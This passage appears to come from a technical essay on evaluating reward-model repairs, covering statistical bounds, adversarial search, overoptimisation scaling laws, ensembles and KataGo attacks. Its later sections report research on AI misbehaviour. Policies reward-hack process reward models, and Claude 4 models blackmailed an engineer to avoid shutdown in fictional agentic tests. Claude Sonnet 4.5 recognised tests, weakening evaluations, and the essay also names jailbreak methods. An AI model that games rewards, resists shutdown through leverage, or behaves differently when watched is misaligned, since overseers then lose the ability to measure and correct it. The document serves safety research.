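If there are no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%. To lower the bound to ten failures in ten million uses, developers would need about three million trials without a failure.

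The trials also have to be independent. If developers make 3,000 pairs by writing 30 variants of each of 100 cases, the variants of one case tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per case and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 pairs count as about 194 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1.5%.

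Finally, the bound applies only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test, and optimisation makes this unlikely. If 0.1% of a policy's responses are bad but the reward model scores them above every good response, a system that samples 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will return a bad response 63% of the time.

### When an average hides ten cases

A test set of 1,000 pairs might include only ten about drug interactions. If the model ranks all ten wrongly and 980 of the other 990 correctly, its overall accuracy is 98%. Ranking all ten correctly would raise that only to 99%, so a developer who looks at overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

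Ten cases are also too few to show that this stratum, or subgroup, is safe. Even if the model ranks all ten correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 cases, all ranked correctly. Developers should therefore decide which strata matter before testing, collect enough cases for each, and report each result separately.

Average accuracy can hide a gap in a single category. In *HARVE*'s tests, eight reward models averaged 68–84% accuracy. One of them, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, scored only 21% on "hedge stripping", which, judging by its name, covers responses with expressions of uncertainty removed. If the 13 categories count equally, raising that score to 100% would add only 6 points to the model's average.

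Weighting categories equally at least keeps a small one from having little effect on the average. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives its six domains equal weight, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. One reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 76.7% but scored 37.2% on following precise instructions, where guessing gives 25%. That domain has 160 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 points. The weakness is therefore real, but a small improvement after a repair would be hard to detect.

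### Families kept out of training

Before starting the repair, developers should hold at least one family of failures out of training to use as a test. A repair can work well on the trained families and barely affect another, as the experiments with word swaps and inserted sentences showed. The held-out family stops being an independent test once developers change the training in response to its results.

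The withheld families should include changes that ought to lower a score and changes that ought to leave it unchanged. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of change to mathematics problems and their solutions, then measured the effect on two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, which score reasoning from 0 to 1. Neither model had been repaired, but the results show how much the choice of family matters.

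| Change | Should the score fall? | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A developer who withheld only rephrasing would find both models almost perfect. Removing the question hardly affects Qwen's score, but a developer who withheld only changed numbers would think Qwen compares solutions carefully with questions. The averages also hide variation between solutions. A false assumption often lowered Qwen's score by the full 1.0, but for many other solutions the score barely moved.

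The row for unrelated questions is less certain. Tiwari and colleagues say Skywork detects the mismatch better, with a typical drop of about 0.8, but Qwen has the larger average drop in their summary statistics.

### A fresh adversary

Running the old adversary again is a weak test. If it learned to put meaningless text in the middle of answers, and developers trained the reward model on those answers, its attacks should now fail. A new adversary might still succeed by putting the same text at the end. The old adversary's failure therefore shows little more than testing the reward model on new examples of the attack it was trained against would show.

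To test the repair properly, developers freeze the repaired model and train a new adversary against it from the same starting point as the first adversary. The search budget should be at least as large as the one that worked on the original model, since a small search can make an incomplete repair look complete. People then judge the responses that appear to be successful attacks. Developers should also run the same search against the original model. If that search also finds nothing, it is too weak to test the repair.

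The zero-failure bound also applies to whole searches. If five adversaries with different random starts all find no failures, the chance that a sixth would find one could still be as high as 45%. Adv-RM needed 192 GPU-hours to train an adversary, so five runs would take 960. It is probably better to use some of that time on a different kind of search, because five runs of one method may have the same limits.

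Tiwari and colleagues showed how a search can miss an obvious failure. They used process reward models' gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the models' scores for eight flawed solutions. On Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average for eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search failed to raise the average score, which was 0.66 with no added text and 0.44 with 100 tokens.

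When the researchers trained a policy against the same Qwen model, however, its score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps. The policy had stopped doing mathematics and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers use the model's score for the worst step as the score for the whole solution, and this sentence contains no wrong step. The token search could add text to a flawed solution but couldn't delete the flawed steps, so it couldn't find this failure. A fresh adversary should be able to make any change that a policy could make.

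### Training a policy against the repaired model

In the last test, developers train a policy against the repaired preference model and check whether true quality rises with the model's score. This takes many human judgments because they have to measure quality repeatedly. Detecting that people prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 780 comparisons, so checking five stages of training would take about 3,900.

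Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost with the gold-reward design. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

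They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks one of n responses. For both, they measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. Each method has its own values of α and β, which depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from n:

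KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The next table uses invented values to show what this means for testing a repair. Both reward models have an α of 1, and the repair lowers β from 0.25 to 0.20. Rewards are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| n | KL | Gold reward before repair | Gold reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
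| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The two models look nearly the same with ten responses, but with 60,000 the policy gains almost twice as much true reward from the repaired model. True reward also peaks at about 1,400 responses instead of about 150. Developers who test with light optimisation could easily miss a successful repair, or approve a model whose policy would get worse with further training.

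Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the reward peaks at 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20 and falls back to zero at about 148.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fitted a new experiment with n up to 60,000. They suggest, more tentatively, that noise in the proxy reduces α, while errors on unfamiliar outputs account for most of β. If so, closing a coverage gap should mainly lower β, as in the table.

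The same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under reinforcement learning as under best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach a similar result, so developers should compare the original and repaired models under the same method. Penalising divergence from the starting policy didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

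A serious limitation of this design is that the gold model may have the same coverage gap. If it also doesn't penalise missing fees, its score will keep rising while the policy learns to hide them. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't measure the difference between the gold labels and what people want. They also doubted that their policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, but a policy that recognises a test could behave better during it. People who know what to look for should therefore judge at least some of the policy's outputs for the repaired family.

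### How later work changed the gold-reward test

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the design to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length, a known shortcut, didn't stop quality from falling and might have made the decline worse, so removing one shortcut is evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

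Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward.

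This peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on how much true reward any policy can gain:

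gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, and over-optimisation becomes a risk. This suggests testing up to that divergence and somewhat beyond. Nobody knows p, so developers still have to look for the peak.

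The theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their rewards, so it describes passive or random data. Adversarial training might do better than the slow growth suggests. Aouad and colleagues list adaptive collection as future work, along with tests on human preferences and actual policy training. Their results held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed a third of the labels.

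### High rewards with almost no correct answers

In their third experiment, Tiwari and colleagues measured true quality by checking the final answers to mathematics problems, so they needed no gold model or human judges. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

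The two reward models failed in different ways. The policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model raised its score from about 0.1 to above 0.8 by writing elaborate but wrong solutions, and its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy trained against the Qwen model earned a perfect score with a single empty sentence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

To find out what Skywork was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one, but rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the policy's reasoning improved, since its accuracy on the training problems had hardly risen.

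In the earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed their scores. That test used a larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a reward model can pass a test on ordinary text and still have a weakness that appears only in text optimised against it.

The policy was small and the problems were hard, so its accuracy probably had little room to fall. The experiment is good evidence that scores can rise without real improvement, but weaker evidence of how much the same reward models would damage a capable policy. Tiwari and colleagues recommend running this kind of training test before deploying a reward model.

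### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Training a policy to test every reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often compare reward models by their accuracy on a public benchmark. How well that accuracy predicts the quality of the policy depends on how hard the policy optimises against the reward model.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. However, best-of-16 is light optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 1.8. At that level, the two reward models in the invented example would give gold rewards of 0.90 and 0.99, even though they behave very differently under stronger optimisation.

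The benchmark was less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a policy with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, close to the 60.3 that a comparable model reached with direct preference optimisation.

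Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or training stages, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Because of these mismatches, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and data. They report each policy's best checkpoint, so their comparison doesn't show whether a policy gets worse with further training.

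Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained the same base model with different reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the resulting models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce models that did worse in the votes. This matches the negative correlation that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found for RewardBench 2.

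Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to match actual use more closely. It combines 16,038 votes by real users with 2,555 prompts. Each prompt has 32 responses from one model, and a program can mark each response as right or wrong. On pairs of one right and one wrong response, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked near the top of RewardBench, chose the right one only 56% of the time.

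The benchmark also records how often a reward model's top choice is correct as the number of responses grows from 1 to 32. If this curve rises and then falls, the reward model can be over-optimised, and developers can see this without training a policy. Many reward models showed this pattern on programming problems. Frick and colleagues say that choosing among 32 responses moves a policy about as far, in KL divergence, as typical reinforcement learning does. But Gao and colleagues found that the two methods use divergence very differently, so a curve that is still rising at 32 responses is weak evidence that the reward model is safe from over-optimisation during reinforcement learning.

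A benchmark can be more informative about one specific property. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that were better at ignoring style on its hard chat pairs produced policies whose results depended less on style. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) doubts the value of general benchmarks because reward models also have to encode an organisation's own rules, such as when to refuse a request. Two reward models may therefore differ because their developers want different things.

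A public benchmark is mainly useful for checking whether repairing a particular coverage gap has harmed the model's ordinary accuracy. It may contain no cases from the gap, so its score could stay the same whether or not the repair worked. A clear drop in the score would show harm, and developers could learn this before training a policy.

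## When relevant cases stay uncovered

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still misrank cases that matter. Developers can repair only the cases that somebody can produce, recognise as wrong and find the resources to cover. Relevant cases stay uncovered under six common conditions. Most of the evidence comes from policies, such as chatbots and game-playing programs. The main exception is research on ensembles, which tested reward models directly.

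### The adversary can't produce the case

A search can find only the failures it can construct. Adv-RM and REFORM vary only the responses, so they miss any failure that needs a new kind of prompt. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 kinds of failure, 400 that occur on existing prompts and 600 that need new ones. A perfect search over responses would find the 400 and then nothing more, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the reward model has no failures left.

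Adversarial training tends to work best against the kind of attack the adversary can write. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), researchers trained an attacker model and a chatbot against each other, mainly to defend against readable prompts. They then tested the trained chatbot against three other attack methods: PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, and GCG, which appends strings of apparently meaningless characters. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench for a Qwen model.

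| Chatbot | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained against the attacker | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The success rate of readable attacks fell to about a fifth or less of its original level, and GCG's fell to about two fifths. Another training method, Self-RedTeam, did slightly better against GCG (23.4%) but much worse against the readable attacks.

A search can also miss cases that it could have produced. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. Earlier researchers had found that a weak adversary could win 97% of its games against KataGo with a cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then captures it.

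Most of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries started as copies of ones that already used the cyclic attack, and they found new versions of it. One started from an earlier saved version that hadn't yet learned the attack. It found a "gift attack", in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of its games. Another adversary started from the same saved version but played a different opponent, and it still ended up with a cyclic attack. A new starting point can therefore lead to a new kind of attack but doesn't guarantee one.

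Weak adversaries can also make a model look robust. In an experiment with nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the adversaries did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The last adversary beat every version, including the three that those adversaries had struggled against. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

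Developers can give the adversary more to vary, as ARES does by building its own prompts, and run several searches from different starting points. The obvious next things to vary are whole conversations and tool use. Each addition lengthens the search and may also produce stranger cases whose labels are missing or disputed.

### Every model makes the same mistake

A search for disagreement works only if at least one model is right. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how often reward models go wrong together. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each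 size and task.

On held-out comparisons, these models performed almost equally well. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of forum posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when picking the best of 16 outputs, and two models from different pretraining runs made different picks more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run rated each other's picks too highly, so a second model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model is a weak check on the first.

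Ensembles helped overall. When one reward model chose from several summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% when the choice was based on the average score of five models with the same pretraining, and 90% with five models that had different pretraining.

Even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent five kinds of reward hacking. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After policy training against the ensemble, about half the answers were. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers trained a policy to write factually consistent news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

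Five invented scores show why combining models doesn't help in such cases. In both rows, the response's true score is 1.0.

| Situation | Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 3.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All are wrong together | 3.3, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The median removes the isolated error, but no way of combining the scores in the second row gives a result close to 1.0. Pessimistic scoring doesn't help much either if it measures uncertainty by how far the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in the data, but underestimate it far from the data. Policy training moves outputs far from the data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

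Another problem with Adv-RM is that its objective steers the adversary away from errors that both reward models share. Suppose the target and the second reward model both mistakenly give a padded list a score of 2.0. With λ at 10, the adversary's reward is 2 − 10 × 2, or −18. An unremarkable response with scores of 0.1 and 0.0 gets a reward of 0.1, so the adversary learns to avoid the padded list.

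A model used for evaluation can share the error too. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated. They found more over-optimisation when they used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons.

These results come from small models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Later research has mostly looked for combinations that take less compute or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles built from small add-ons to a shared model, averages of several models' weights, and reward models that send each input to specialised parts of one network. These methods can reduce errors from chance differences in training, but they can't be relied on to remove an error that all the models learned from the same comparisons.

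To find a shared error, developers need information from outside the ensemble. They can get some with little effort by counting simple features in the policy's outputs. A rise in lists from 8% to 50% of outputs is obvious without any reward model, and developers can then ask people to compare lists with plain answers that have the same content. This works only for features they think to count.

### Too many variants to patch one by one

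Go should be an easy setting for adversarial training. The rules limit what an adversary can do, the result of the game gives a label that isn't in doubt, and better defence doesn't require worse play. The cyclic attack is also simple enough that people can explain to a beginner how to stop it. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against it, then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The program plays better the more positions it searches before each move, and 64 are enough to beat any human.

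| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written cyclic positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions added | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
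| Different type of neural network | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence after the original attack became known. The original adversary no longer won any games against the defended program. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%.

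In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. Each version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with. The final version also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, so the earlier repairs had lasted. It still lost 81% of its games to a new adversary that had used less than 5% as much compute.

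The rings in these attacks look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each version without learning what they had in common. Suppose a weakness has 1,000 variants, and repairing one also repairs nine others. Nine rounds would then repair at most 90 variants. If each repair covered 200 variants, five rounds could repair all 1,000. The number of variants each repair covers therefore matters much more than a few extra rounds. The failed transfer between families of text edits suggests that reward models also generalize too little from each repair.

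The Go results concern policies, but the fault is in how the network evaluates positions, a task similar to a reward model's. Encouragingly, the new adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so faster ways to find them would help most.

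A reward model may also need less robustness than a Go program. A Go adversary can keep training until it wins, but a policy trains against the reward model for a limited time and is penalized for moving away from its starting point. The repair is good enough for that training run if the remaining failures are too rare or too hard for the policy to find. Developers would need to test the reward model again for a later run with a stronger policy or a smaller penalty.

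### New cases appear after training

The set of relevant cases also changes over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who was among the first to write about AI alignment, uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for one way this happens. When developers block a bad strategy that scores highly, the system moves to the best-scoring strategy they haven't blocked, which is often a close relative of the first. In this invented example, developers repair a reward model that used to favour leaving out a withdrawal fee:

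| How the advice handles the fee | Score before repair | Score after repair | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 5.0 | −2.0 | −3 |
| Mentions it at the end of a long appendix | 4.8 | 4.8 | −2 |
| States it plainly | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

After the repair, the policy hides the fee in an appendix. The true value of its advice rises from −3 to −2, although advice worth 3 was available. The adversary that won 92% of its games against KataGo likewise needed only a slight variant of the attack the developer had blocked.

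Yudkowsky also warns about "missing the weird". When people look for ways to achieve a goal, they tend to consider only those they would find acceptable. Someone writing test cases for "make the user satisfied" might include flattery but not a plan to stop dissatisfied users from replying. An automated search isn't biased toward sensible options in this way, so it can complement human test writers.

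Adversarial training can't cover an option that doesn't exist yet. If a chatbot that gives financial advice later gains permission to move money, it could avoid a fee by closing a customer's account without asking, and no earlier comparison would show whether people want that. Existing labels can also become wrong when the world changes, even if the policy stays the same. For example, if a new law abolishes a withdrawal fee, an earlier comparison in which people preferred a warning about that fee now has the wrong label.

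Some evidence from reward models suggests that policy training itself produces unfamiliar cases. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to write summaries and regularly had several reward models rank its latest outputs. The rankings agreed less and less as training continued, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. Growing disagreement can therefore be a sign that new judgments are needed, but it won't reveal errors that the models share.

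The argument about unblocked strategies is strongest when the policy optimises hard. Suppose an odd strategy has a starting probability of one in a billion and scores 5 points above everything else. Under the formula for the best policy, its probability is only about 1 in 7 million when β is 1, but 99% when β is 0.2. Real training might never find such a rare strategy, because the policy has to produce it before training can reinforce it, though a new tool can make the strategy common from the start.

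Developers should therefore collect comparisons for a new tool or task before they let the policy use it freely. Until then, the policy can propose an action and wait for a person to approve or refuse it. These decisions would also be useful training data.

### Cases that nobody can construct in advance

Some failures occur only on inputs that a model would recognise in use but that nobody can produce beforehand. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but may have no feasible way to recover them from their product. A model could in principle contain a fault that appears only when the input includes the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but no adversary could find them to trigger the fault. The same difficulty would arise with a model that had learned to behave well only when it detected a test.

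More ordinary cases include a genuine court order or news of an event that hasn't happened yet. An adversary can imitate both, but a model might treat the imitation differently from the real thing.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) that good average behaviour isn't enough if a single failure could be catastrophic, so developers also need some assurance about the worst input. Ordinary adversarial training can provide that assurance only if the adversary can construct that input.

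Evan Hubinger developed a possible solution in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The adversary describes a class of inputs instead of producing one, and an overseer estimates how much risk the class contributes:

risk = P(an input from this class occurs in use) × P(the model fails on such an input)

Training then penalises the model for this risk. Suppose a model acting as a financial adviser receives a genuine court order in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the overseer estimates that it would mishandle 30% of them. The risk is 3 failures per million conversations. If a more common situation occurs once in 1,000 conversations and the model mishandles it 0.1% of the time, the risk is 1 per million. Training should therefore prioritise court orders, even though nobody can produce a real one for testing.

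The second probability is hard to estimate, because nobody can run the model on an input that doesn't exist. Hubinger's proposal relies on tools that let the overseer examine the model's internal computation. If those tools give wrong results, the estimate could be wrong by any amount, and training might teach the model to pass the tools' checks without removing the fault.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks faster with relaxed adversarial training and latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside a network instead of its input, but they tested neither. The closest evidence from reward models comes from Tamber and colleagues, whose medium-strength training on slightly shifted word representations did little to stop attacks found by search. This is only weak evidence against relaxed methods, because a small shift in word representations doesn't describe a class of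 situations.

Developers can sometimes build a close equivalent of the missing case. They can't factor a given 600-digit number, but they can multiply two primes they have chosen and test the model on the product. This would expose a fault that depends on prime factors in general, but not one tied to a particular number. If the missing case involves a court order, they could use real orders from past cases with the names changed.

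### Training contexts are narrower than use

Developers may cover the right topics but only in one setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, the models acted as agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) and sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their training against harmful behaviour had used conversations without tools.

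Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour: the training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They think the gap was mostly responsible. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning made the behaviour less common, which counts against the first two explanations, and better safety data made a large difference. They suggest that where safety training provides too little coverage, a model falls back on what it learned from general text, including stories about dangerous AI.

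To test whether varied settings help, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to existing training conversations that contained harmful requests. They left the requests unchanged. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present. Even so, a model trained on a mixture that included these versions improved faster on the agentic tests than one trained only on the simple conversations. The researchers describe the gain as small but significant.

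Training on about 10,000 examples of proper behaviour in scenarios like the tests lowered the average rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. A different dataset, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma and never has to act itself, reached a similar rate with 1/28 as much text. It also produced better results in a broader assessment covering other kinds of bad behaviour.

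Most of this evidence concerns policies, but one result points to the same gap in a reward model. Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF to choose training examples, which worked even worse than the set that brought the rate down to 15%. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on appropriate behaviour in agentic settings. The evidence is indirect because they measured the policy trained on the chosen examples.

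Developers can check a reward model for this gap with little effort by taking comparisons it already ranks correctly, adding the same tool descriptions and background instructions to both sides, and seeing whether the rankings change. Comparisons between sequences of actions would still need new labels, since two agents can write the same final message after doing very different things.

Even after varied training, developers need to keep looking for uncovered cases. In a follow-up to its blackmail tests, Anthropic reported substantial progress on those tests but found other concerning behaviour when it explored a wide range of simulated workplaces.

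### The case for a broader training set

In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026), Seth Herd argues that developers should train AI systems on situations well beyond the next product's expected use. His proposal concerns systems that make decisions, but the same reasoning applies to reward models.

Herd objects to the usual distinction between cases that resemble the training data and cases that don't, because it leaves out how far a case is from the data and in what direction. He compares the training data to an island, and his example is a network that recognises forks. The last column applies his categories to a reward model for financial advice.

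| Location | Training and test for forks | Equivalent for financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Train on three and five prongs, test on four | Train on small and large fees, test on medium ones |
| Bay | Train on three to five prongs, test on two or six | Test on a fee larger than any in the data |
| Open sea | Test on a wooden, two-pronged fork, seen from below in strange light | Test on an agent that manages the account itself |

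A lake is a gap with training data on all sides, so a network that has learned the right concept should handle it correctly. A test case in a bay lies outside the data in one important respect, while one on the open sea differs from the data in many respects at once. Herd places a chatbot that ends up running large parts of the world on the open sea.

Herd proposes broadening the training cases in two ways. Developers can add new decisions, such as how to respond when a user argues convincingly that the system should escape its developer's control to prevent a disaster. They can also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the scenario's length and setting. The results from *Teaching Claude Why* support the second approach most directly, since adding useless tools to the training cases helped. Herd suggests generating many of the new cases adversarially and keeping them to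 a small share of training to limit the cost.

Filling gaps surrounded by covered cases is the safest part of the proposal, because the surrounding cases usually make the correct answers clear. When covered cases only partly surround a gap, developers first have to decide what the right answer is. Far from any covered cases, success on a few examples may show only that the system can handle those examples.

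Herd himself is unsure how much broader training would help. He warns that training a system to reach certain conclusions about its own goals could backfire if the rest of its training conflicts with those conclusions. A system that reasons well might notice the conflict and reject them.

One commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions of text, and pointed out that widening the data even slightly could spread it very thinly. For example, widening the range by 50% in each of 20 independent dimensions multiplies the volume by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, so developers would need about 3,300 times as many examples to keep the same density. Neural networks don't need uniform density to generalise, but with an increase this large, developers can't fill the whole space and have to choose where to add examples.

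Another commenter asked why developers wouldn't use the process that generates good decisions to make the decisions directly. Herd answered that training on its output is more efficient and makes the behaviour part of the model. The commenter also suspected that the generated examples would contain only obvious generalisations from existing text. If so, they would fill gaps between cases the training data already covers but add little coverage beyond them.

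### Whether broader training uses up the test

The most serious objection is that training on the important cases leaves developers with nothing to test on. One commenter argued that Anthropic had already tried Herd's proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more likely to notice when it was being tested. Herd found this discouraging, though he thought more varied examples might help.

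Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to its blackmail tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports its tests of the model, supports part of the commenter's claim. In about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor, the model refused or remarked that something looked like a test or a trick. Anthropic expects this is related to its wider training on behaviour broadly similar to what the tests cover, but says it doesn't fully know the cause. The card doesn't describe any experiment that removes this training and measures the change.

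The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found an increase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. The training may therefore have made the model more likely to mention a suspicion without making it much better at recognising tests.

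Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested seems to affect some results. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, harmful behaviour increased in some cases when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with artificial scenarios. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so this awareness doesn't account for the whole improvement.

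The original tests had nevertheless lost much of their value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in only 2 of about 52,000 prompts, but the prompts were variants of three basic scenarios, so they were weaker evidence than their number suggests. If results within each scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction would reduce the 52,000 prompts to about six independent trials. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to report full results from these tests. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model often recognised the scenarios and that the company didn't trust the tests to predict behaviour in real situations.

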